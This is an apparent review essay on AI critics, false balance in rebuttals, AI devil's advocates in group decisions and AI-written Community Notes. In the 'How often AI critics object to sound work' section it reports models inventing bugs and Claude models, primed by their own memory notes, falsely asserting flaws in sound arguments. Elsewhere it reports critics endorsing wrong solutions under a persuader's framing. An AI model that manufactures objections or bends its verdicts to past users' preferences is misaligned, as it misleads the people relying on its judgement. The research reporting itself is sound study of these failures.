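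Even a good published record would be a less reliable guide to a critic's accuracy than to a doctor's. A campaign can test its messages on a popular critic and send only those that the critic fails to fault or answers badly, whereas nobody selects diseases to fool a particular doctor. The critic would then be less accurate on the messages that people receive than it was in the tests. Si and colleagues' figures imply that ChatGPT's explanations were more useful than the passages only if ChatGPT was right about at least 70% of the claims. Its actual accuracy was 78%, so a persuader could have made the explanations less useful than the passages without choosing its claims very carefully.

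*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises a more general worry about trusting arguments from AI. It argues that people would lose some of their justification for any belief they form through argument if AI systems that are far more persuasive than people, but not reliably truthful, became common. Philosophers call this kind of problem an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to think that your evidence doesn't support your conclusion. For example, a wall looking red is normally good evidence that it is red, but not once you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Similarly, finding an argument convincing is normally some evidence that its conclusion is true, but not if a machine can make false conclusions equally convincing.

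In the final experiment by Jones and colleagues, when a chatbot disagreed with participants on the last question, it persuaded them 78% of the time if its answer was true and 63% of the time if it was false. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% and finds the chatbot persuasive should raise their belief in its answer only to about 55%. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, so being persuaded by a person should have raised belief to about 66%. The difference between chatbots and people could be due to chance, but it is in the direction the philosophical argument predicts.

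The argument applies to critics as well as persuaders. A reader who sides with the more convincing of two AI-written cases may learn little about which is true. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns that persuasive systems could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people accept arguments for what they already want to believe. Having two polished cases to choose from makes this easy. Opening the accounts and finding the land sale avoids the problem, because that evidence doesn't depend on how well either system writes. Relying on a critic's tested record also avoids it, provided that the testers were independent and used claims similar to the one in question.

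## Evidence on false balance when every claim gets a rebuttal

A rebuttal can mislead people who never weigh its arguments, because they may take its presence as a sign that the question is open. Suppose a town's swimming pool passed all 52 of its weekly water tests last year, and the council says the water is safe. An AI critic that has to rebut every claim replies that weekly tests can miss a brief contamination. That is true, but a weak objection to a year of clean results. The claim and the objection take up about the same space on a screen, so someone reading quickly may conclude that experts disagree about whether the water is safe.

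If a critic would object to a claim whatever the evidence, the fact that it objected gives no information about whether the claim is true, so readers should ignore that fact. Experiments suggest that people find this difficult, even when they know how the objection was produced.

### Two sides in the newspapers

Much of the evidence comes from journalism, where reporters have long tried to be fair by quoting both sides of a dispute. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. The study sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles, and 340 articles in the sample dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

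In 53% of the 340 articles, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Only 6% left out the sceptical view, and the remaining 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution.

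Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters often lack the time and expertise to check scientific claims, so they quote an opponent instead. An automatic critic could give a social platform a similar excuse not to judge whether posts are accurate, because every post would already have a reply.

Newspaper coverage of climate change has since become more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* covers 4,856 articles published by 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Nine in ten of those articles accurately reported the science on human contributions to climate change, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*. This sample and the earlier one come from different sets of newspapers, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

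### What readers infer from two opposing comments

These studies show what newspapers printed but not what their readers concluded. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested readers directly and gave them information that should have protected them from being misled by false balance.

In one experiment, 393 people each read a statement that a panel of leading economists had voted on, with a table showing the exact percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were nearly unanimous on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, where 38% agreed and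 36% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side and were told that the comments came from opposite sides.

The comments made people see less agreement among economists on the nearly unanimous statements but hardly changed how much agreement they saw on the divided ones. People also became less likely to say that economists agreed enough on the nearly unanimous statements to guide government policy. Showing the table before rather than after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

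Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with films. Participants saw how many critics had given each film good, mixed or bad reviews and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most favourable and the most hostile review. In the third experiment, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for acclaimed films from 88.9 to 84.0, while the estimate for mediocre films barely changed. The excerpts blurred the difference between acclaimed and mediocre films more in this experiment than in the other two, probably because participants had to rate each excerpt and so paid more attention to it. An AI critique shown prominently might therefore distort readers' judgement more than one they have to click to see.

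These effects were modest, and participants could still tell the two kinds of film apart. The experiments measured what participants thought the experts believed, on topics where few participants had strong views, so they don't show how much a rebuttal changes readers' own beliefs.

Koehler offers several possible explanations. The one that best fits an automatic critic is that people don't account for how comments were selected. In a 1980 experiment that Koehler describes, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even after learning that this one was unusually cruel. If that is the cause, a label such as "this critic answers every claim" may not help much. Another possible explanation is that two opposing comments make people picture two camps of experts and shift their estimates towards an even split. Showing comments in proportion to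 expert opinion might correct this, but the carbon tax would need about 46 supporting comments for every opposing one.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested a more practical correction in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when a mainstream view appeared beside it and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. Some participants then read a *weight-of-evidence statement*, a description of where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, this led them to give less weight to people who deny climate change.

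This finding can be reconciled with Koehler's results, where exact percentages didn't prevent the distortion, because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler's participants all saw the percentages, so the experiments measured the distortion that remained. Imundo and Rapp measured the effect of a weight-of-evidence statement on people who had read the contrarian view. Together, the studies suggest that such a statement reduces the distortion, but that leaving out a weak objection would be better. Presentation may matter too. Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines and autism by Dixon and colleagues, in which figures on expert opinion worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

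### How often AI critics object to sound work

To create false balance, a newspaper had to find someone willing to dispute the science, but an AI critic can dispute any claim. In an early example, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), then at OpenAI, trained a model to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. When asked for a critique, the model had to supply one even if the summary was perfect. Reviewers who saw eight of its critiques with each AI-written summary found fault with 78% of the summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone. The reviewers who saw critiques also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

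Saunders and colleagues tested whether an AI critic helped reviewers see real flaws or led them to report false ones. The writer of each summary planted a flaw in it and later judged every criticism. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The share of their criticisms that were valid was about the same (71% and 73%). But reviewers with the critic made more criticisms, so by these figures the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary had a flaw, so the test can't show how often the critic led people to reject a sound one.

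*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported a similar trade-off with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review computer code. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, often by deleting some, the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own but more than those people wrote alone.

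Some objections to apparently sound work are correct. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the gap may be due to deference to the critic, but the first reviewers had probably also missed real faults.

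An accurate objection can also mislead. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a critic that rejected the AI reasoning behind 181 (93%) of 195 correct answers to geometry problems. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts, including eight rejections, and agreed with them all. The solvers had often reached the right answer by inventing facts or misapplying theorems. The critic also rejected the reasoning behind all 195 wrong answers in the comparison, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. Someone who thought an answer was 50% likely to be right should have lowered that only to 48% after a rejection.

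A council can defend a sound decision with a bad argument, and a reader who learns that the argument is flawed may conclude that the decision is wrong. Making the critique assistant more accurate would not prevent this. The critique would need a separate note on whether it applies to the decision itself.

Newer models rarely attack sound arguments unless something pushes them to. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to comment briefly on 40 short arguments with no logical flaw. With no record of earlier conversations, each model asserted a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. They then repeated the test, giving each model notes it had written to itself after ten other conversations with users who wanted rigour and described having been hurt by lenient feedback. The rate rose to 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, about 60% for Opus 4.7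 and 65% for Sonnet 5.

Opus 4.7, for example, reviewed a sensible business argument that a company could serve existing and new customers at once. In ten attempts without a note, it did not claim any flaw and praised the writer for avoiding a false choice. With each of its ten notes, it claimed there was a flaw, and with the one from a student's request for strict grading, it accused the writer of attacking a straw man. Sonnet 4.6 graded a mathematical olympiad proof that human graders had given full marks. It never marked the proof down in ten attempts without a note, but it did with six of its ten notes, including one from a user who had asked for blunt criticism of their arguments.

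Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. Two readers could therefore show the same claim to the same personal assistant and get different verdicts because of what each had said in an unrelated conversation.

The low rate without notes also slightly understates the problem, because Liang and colleagues counted only replies that asserted a flaw and left out those that merely raised doubts. Even without a note, Opus 4.7 listed vague evidence among the business argument's weaknesses, and a reader who sees such a list beside a sound claim may still infer a dispute.

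Over-criticism probably differs between models as well. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five models checked 15 correct database queries. One model reported faults in 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 33%, and two models reported none. With so few queries, these differences could be due to chance.

### Balance in the models' own answers

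On settled science, models don't seem to drift into false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) collected 135,000 answers from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how sceptical the user sounded. None of the models shifted towards presenting the consensus as one view among several. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as much language affirming the consensus when the user sounded strongly sceptical.

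There were exceptions. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Its statements of fact about climate also weakened over five turns of growing pressure, although its rebuttals of climate myths became firmer. Cheon mainly measured how often certain words and phrases appeared in single answers, which is a rough guide to what a reader would take from them.

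*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions on several topics. The models gave a balanced answer instead in at most 11% of cases, mainly on abortion and LGBT rights, where disagreements are largely about values. The rate was low partly because the instructions asked for a yes or no. Still, the results suggest that much of an AI critic's false balance would come from a rule that it must always object, which its designers can remove.

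### When a critic should speak

One alternative is to let the critic agree or stay silent. The model trained by Saunders and colleagues could estimate whether an answer had any flaw, and its operators could have used this estimate to decide whether to request a critique. But a critic allowed to agree may do so too easily. In the coding and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics could endorse a solution, and in all five pairings they endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. In at least 85% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had accepted the other model's framing of the problem instead of checking it. A persuader could exploit this by supplying a convenient framing.

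Publishing how often a critic objects to sound claims would help readers decide how seriously to take its objections. But the share of its objections that would fall on sound claims also depends on how many of the claims it sees are false. The table shows this share. The first two critics catch 80% of false claims.

| Critic | If one claim in ten is false | If half of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
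| Objects to 4% of sound claims | 31% | 5% |
| Objects to 60% of sound claims | 87% | 43% |
| Answers every claim | 90% | 50% |

Even a critic as restrained as the Claude models without notes would direct nearly a third of its objections at sound claims if most of what it read was true. A published rate also requires testers who know which claims are sound, and people easily get this wrong, as they did with the "flawless" ChatGPT answers. The tests must also include sound claims, because otherwise a critic that objects to everything would get the best score. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty questions and images, used only flawed inputs in its main version. After valid ones were added, models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms.

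A critic could also summarise where the evidence lies before it objects. In the swimming pool example, it would report that a year of tests supports the council and then mention the small remaining risk. Koehler notes that the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR adopted similar rules for their journalists. The main objection is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled. The *New York Times* did so for evolution, stating in its own voice that the theory faced no credible scientific challenge. Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* reports that, on climate change, the newspaper moved towards stating that people were causing the warming, without dismissing sceptics altogether.

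An editor makes a few such decisions and can defend each one in public, but an AI critic would make thousands a day. Most would involve questions on which nobody has polled experts, such as the economics of a town's swimming pool. A majority of experts can also be wrong, and stating their view would then make a correct objection easier to dismiss.

Another approach is to have the critic object only when its estimate of the probability that a claim is false exceeds a threshold. As with warnings, the threshold should depend on the stakes. It can be lower when a false claim, for instance about medicine, could do far more damage than a mistaken objection. Whoever weighs these harms has great influence over what readers see. The approach also relies on the critic's estimate, which may be badly wrong when a persuader has hidden the flaw well.

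*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) sets a threshold that depends less on the critic's confidence. A critique counts only if it includes evidence, such as a counterexample, that a separate verifier can check within a fixed budget and uphold. The critic can also object that an answer leaves out too much to be checkable. For a political claim, that could mean pointing out that a council has never published the survey it quotes. This threshold would block many weak objections, but also some correct ones that have no short proof. It would not block a true but trivial objection, such as the one about weekly water tests, so the critic would still have to judge whether its point matters.

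None of these rules works well for questions of value, where two sides can both be right. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) says that false balance arises when journalists cover facts using a method that suits opinions. Boykoff and Boykoff applied their test to both facts and opinions. According to ScienceBlog, they classed 78% of coverage of what to do about warming as balanced, and they treated this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they confused scientific findings with what people ought to do. That objection seems right, because how much to spend on limiting warming depends partly on what people think they owe to future generations. A critic that treated everything about climate change as settled would shut out that debate, so it has to apply any rule to individual claims.

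Even a single claim can mix fact and value. In Koehler's experiment, 86% of the economists agreed and 4% disagreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare. The dissenter Koehler quoted thought the policy was probably good but objected that efficiency differs from welfare and that some people would lose. A count of experts makes this look like a fringe view, although economists have no special authority on how much those losses matter. On such questions, a critic can add a consideration without calling the original claim false. For example, closing the pool may save money and also do the most harm to people who can't afford a private gym. A resident who accepts both points still has to decide which matters more.

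## Studies of AI devil's advocates in individual and group decisions

A council deciding whether to close the pool has the same problem, and once most members favour closure, the rest may also stop looking for reasons against it. Some organisations appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone who must argue against the view the group favours, whatever their own opinion. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood from 1587 until 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). A language model could do this job at every meeting for almost nothing. Requiring it to object risks false balance, but the group would have time to discuss the objection.

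### Assigned and sincere dissent among people

Management researchers have studied two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposal. In dialectical inquiry, someone also puts forward a counterproposal. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research, groups performed better with either method than with approaches that relied on experts and avoided conflict.

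In Schweiger and Sandberg's *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (1989), groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations than their average member did, while groups that simply sought consensus did not. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but the groups took longer to finish their plans. Devil's advocacy also seems to help people deciding alone. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, in which individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

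The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagrees, and tested this in two experiments. In the first, people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the other three members of their group were scripted. In some groups, one of these three argued for a high sum. The arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that the member was giving a personal opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

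Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know the first kind's real view, but they knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument and that the third agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions. Even the devil's advocate known to agree with the assigned argument made no significant difference.

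The two lines of research are compatible. The management researchers mostly compared devil's advocacy with having no organised disagreement, while Nemeth compared it with real disagreement. A devil's advocate may well be better than nothing and worse than a sincere opponent. Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone made a better decision.

### Which findings should apply to a machine

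A model told to object to a position will do so even if it would endorse that position when asked directly. It therefore resembles an assigned devil's advocate much more than a sincere dissenter.

Sincere dissent may be powerful because it is evidence that a case is less clear than it looked. If a colleague has studied the same case and honestly reached a different conclusion, that is probably true. An assigned objection doesn't provide this evidence, and neither does an objection from a critic that answers every claim. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument offered the same evidence and still had no effect.

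Nemeth's own explanation is that people don't engage in the same way with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people rethink more because someone truly believes something different than because of the information in the argument.

If that is right, an AI devil's advocate would provide only the benefit that comes from the content of an objection, not the benefit that comes from the objector's conviction. The land sale undermines the £2 million figure whoever points it out. So an AI should help most when a group lacks a fact or has overlooked an option, and least when the group has everything it needs and doesn't want to reconsider. One finding counts against this prediction, because Tomaino's participants changed their minds more even though they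 saw the AI's position as fixed. However, they were talking to a single partner, with no one else in the room who shared their view.

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and three colleagues presented an early system of this kind, built for groups that were also receiving a recommendation from another AI. The devil's advocate could challenge either the recommendation or the group's majority. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, cite research in which groups relied on AI decisions more than individuals did, which is a reason to challenge the recommendation. They also write that chatbots critique the output of other AI systems effectively but struggle against the prevailing opinion in a group. This is roughly what one would expect if conviction matters, because members are less invested in a machine's recommendation than in their own opinion.

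In the experiments below, the AI spoke at fixed intervals, defended an assigned position or reacted to how the conversation was going. An AI that objected only when it had found something wrong would come closer to sincere dissent.

### Whether groups decide correctly

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on accuracy. It used a *hidden profile*, a task in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what each of them alone knows. Groups of three used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, every member saw the same four ratings plus two that nobody else could see. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person.

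The 414 participants formed 138 groups. A third of the groups had no help. In another third, an AI assistant posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest, each member had a private assistant. Whenever someone wrote a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or play devil's advocate. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70 out of 100. Devil's advocacy scored highly when members were agreeing quickly without raising objections. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct choice of candidate.

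Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With a shared assistant, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the number was the same with private assistants.

This is a large gain from an AI that had less information than the people it was helping. People who read the same AI debate and then discussed it became no more accurate, but in this task each member held different facts, so a better discussion could bring out information the others lacked. Groups with a shared assistant mentioned 2.3 of the six privately held ratings of the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help, so most of the private information still went unmentioned. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, although they decided just as well.

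It is unknown how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy. Most participants saw at least one devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, and no group received only devil's advocate messages. Córdova and colleagues also mention earlier work in which an AI facilitator led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate, which complicates the result further. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with an AI, and these groups exchanged about 60% more messages that signalled agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups that already leaned towards the right candidate and needed help to settle on it. That help is useful to a hiring committee, but a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement, and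 encouraging it might do harm in a group that a persuader had already pushed towards the wrong answer. Nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead the others, and every member earned a bonus if the group got it right.

### Whether groups consider more arguments

Many political questions have no right answer that a group could reach by pooling its facts. For these, an AI can at least make sure that people have heard the main arguments. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a program called ArgumentBot that does this without taking a side. It compares a discussion with a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. It then picks a random argument that nobody has mentioned and asks whether participants have considered it, adding a sentence of explanation.

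In two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health services should use AI. Some groups included a bot, which sent messages after two, five and eight minutes. The researchers excluded its messages when counting arguments.

| What the group saw | First experiment: different arguments per group | Second experiment: different arguments per group |
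|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 |

The increase was small, at between one and two extra arguments. The bot made three suggestions in each discussion, so participants may simply have adopted some of those. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but give an example in which a suggestion seemed to prompt new ideas. In the second experiment, the increase was statistically significant only when the bot appeared as a moderator, whether or not it was labelled as AI.

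Disclosing that the bot was an AI made no detectable difference to the number of arguments. This is encouraging for honest operators, who have to disclose it. It also fits the idea that a point, such as a suggestion to consider rare symptoms, can be useful even when it isn't made sincerely.

Participants did not feel that the discussion had become fairer. The bot had no effect on how evenly people contributed. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had less opportunity to take part, and with three of the bot's four versions they rated the discussion as less representative of different views. Vuk and colleagues propose that some of the bot's suggestions interrupted the exchange, and that people with fringe opinions may have felt left out because the experts' list didn't include them. Whoever writes such a list decides which arguments count as missing. But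 a fixed list is easy to publish, and outsiders can object to it in a way they can't with text a model generates.

The topic probably made the bot's task easier, because few people have fixed loyalties on AI in healthcare. A suggestion that seems helpful in that discussion might seem partisan in one about immigration.

### Whether a junior member is heard

Sometimes a group member has a counterargument but is afraid to voice it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They divided 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group spent 20 minutes choosing whom to promote or which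 contractor to hire.

Every group made one decision without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also message the AI privately, and it would reword the message and post it as its own. The seniors did not know about the private channel, and because the AI also posted its own objections, they could not tell which ones came from the junior.

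The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to express disagreement | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

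Counterarguments from the AI alone made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but did not make them feel safer. The private channel worsened all three ratings. In interviews, juniors described watching the group disregard their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

This looks like Nemeth's result from the other direction, since the junior had a real objection and sending it through an AI made it look like an assigned one. The parallel is loose, because the juniors' opinions came from their instructions and the researchers did not record what the seniors were thinking. There were also only 12 juniors in each AI condition. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about trying to protect dissenters by letting an AI speak for them.

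Lee and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that the private channel increased juniors' participation. Juniors with the channel typed about 709 characters, compared with 578 for those without any AI, but they did not send more messages, and the difference in typing was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The 2025 paper by Lee and colleagues covers 48 people in 12 groups who had only the counterarguments. Its figures for how safe juniors felt with the AI are identical to those in the later paper, so it appears to describe the same groups and is not separate confirmation. The interviews add that one junior felt less alone because somebody else in the discussion disagreed too, while another wondered whether the AI was worth the trouble if the decision would be the same anyway.

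The second junior had a point, since final decisions across the study matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and colleagues write that the counterarguments left decisions largely unchanged. The tasks had no right answer, so this was not necessarily a failure. But it means that an AI devil's advocate can make people happier with a decision it has hardly affected. A manager could install one for that effect alone, and staff surveys would make it look effective.

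### How much effort it takes

Objections take attention to consider, which could cancel out their benefit. So far, studies have measured little added workload. Participants in the hiring experiment rated their workload about the same with and without an AI. In the Korean groups that received only counterarguments, the average workload rating rose from 3.93 to 4.12 out of 7. That difference could be due to chance, although a study of 48 people could easily miss a modest increase.

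The private channel was more demanding. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the group and what to tell the AI, and then wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, by which time the conversation might have moved on. Repetition is another problem. One senior said the AI's objections were a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on. An AI that objects only when a group is agreeing too quickly might keep people's attention longer than one that objects on schedule, but nobody has compared the two directly.

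### Receiving an objection or producing one

An AI critic can also ask readers to make the best case against their own beliefs, instead of supplying the objections itself. This might well work better. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which arguments that people produced themselves changed their attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments they received from others. This advantage shrank when the arguments were hard to think of.

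Zhu and colleagues tested both approaches with 527 American Republicans and Democrats. Most argued with GPT-5.1 for about 16 minutes about a political issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some defended their own view while the AI argued against it. Others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. A further 58 people wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view.

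People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the other side on the issue than people who argued against their own view (by 0.20 standard deviations), and warmed more to people who disagreed with them (by 0.21). The researchers had expected arguing against oneself to do more to reduce hostility between the two sides. People who defended their view against the AI also shifted their position more than people who defended theirs in an essay, by 0.43 standard deviations.

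For people arguing against their own view, the AI had no such advantage over writing an essay, and it left them feeling less understanding of the other side than the essay writers did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable chatbot defend the participants' real view discouraged them from reconsidering it.

The experiment is an imperfect comparison of receiving objections with producing them, because everyone who argued against their own view in a chat also received many good arguments *for* it. About 17% of those told to do this never argued against their view at all. The essay on its own is a cleaner test of producing objections, but too few people wrote one to settle the question.

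Arguing against one's own view may have a delayed effect. Two weeks later, people who had done it with the AI scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's perspective. This is weak evidence at best, because the researchers had not planned the analysis, a third of the participants did not come back, and the comparison group for this result had only ten people. The warmth that came from receiving objections had worn off by the two-week follow-up. People arguing against their own view became less hostile to the other side when the AI looked for common ground than when it tried to win.

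None of these outcomes measures accuracy. The AI opposed whatever a person believed, so it would have moved someone who started out right about a factual point towards the wrong answer. Among the people who received objections, Zhu and colleagues largely measured persuasion by a machine, which had the useful side effect of making opponents seem less unreasonable for a while.

People may also need more time to produce objections than these participants had. Nemeth told Schlitz that after Finchwood Capital, an investment firm, decides on a purchase, someone spends several days writing a case against it and then has to answer questions about that case. Nemeth considers this about as close to a real dissenter as a group can get without having one. The process is also exhausting, so it suits a large investment better than a post on social media. Participants in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues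 rated their mental effort at about 7 out of 9 after only a quarter of an hour.

Readers can't come up with facts they don't know, however hard they think. A resident who favours closing the pool could work out that pensioners would lose their exercise and that schools would have to travel, but not that the £2 million came from a land sale. A sensible assistant might first ask for the resident's own objections and then add only the missing facts. Nobody has yet tested that combination against a persuader.

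## Field evidence: AI-written context notes on social platforms

Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), adds context to misleading posts. Volunteers have written the notes since 2021, and AI systems have also written them since September 2025. People still decide which notes appear. X publishes the notes and their ratings, so researchers can study how people rate AI-written notes outside an experiment. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar programmes.

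### How a note reaches readers

Suppose someone posts on X that a town saved £2 million by closing its swimming pool. A contributor who thinks this is misleading writes a short note about a land sale and links to the town's accounts. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons for their rating. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score. X shows the note to everyone under the post if the score is high, and marks it as unhelpful if the score is low. If the score is in between, the note needs more ratings and ordinary readers don't see it.

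With a simple majority vote, whichever political camp had more raters would control the notes. X instead uses a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the programme's original name, set out the model behind it. The model predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, by adding four terms:

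predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics, and on X these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the viewpoint term is positive, which raises the predicted rating regardless of the note's quality. X decides whether to display a note using only the quality term, which had to reach 0.40 in the 2022 version.

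The example below uses an average of 0.4, a leniency of 0 for every rater, and viewpoints of −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters | Quality term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.10 | No |
| Note B | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.45 | Yes |

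Note A would win a simple vote, but the model can give it a quality of only 0.1. It can fit the note's ratings with a left-leaning viewpoint of −0.5, which adds 0.5 for raters on the left (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1) and subtracts 0.5 for those on the right (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0). Both sides liked Note B equally, so viewpoint can't explain its ratings, and the model attributes them to quality.

The real algorithm also pulls every quality term towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to overcome this. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than about two-thirds of the time. This rule kept out careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

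### How AI systems became note writers

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and AI systems should both write notes, but only people should rate them. They argued that people trust the programme because of who evaluates the notes, so who drafts them matters less. Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

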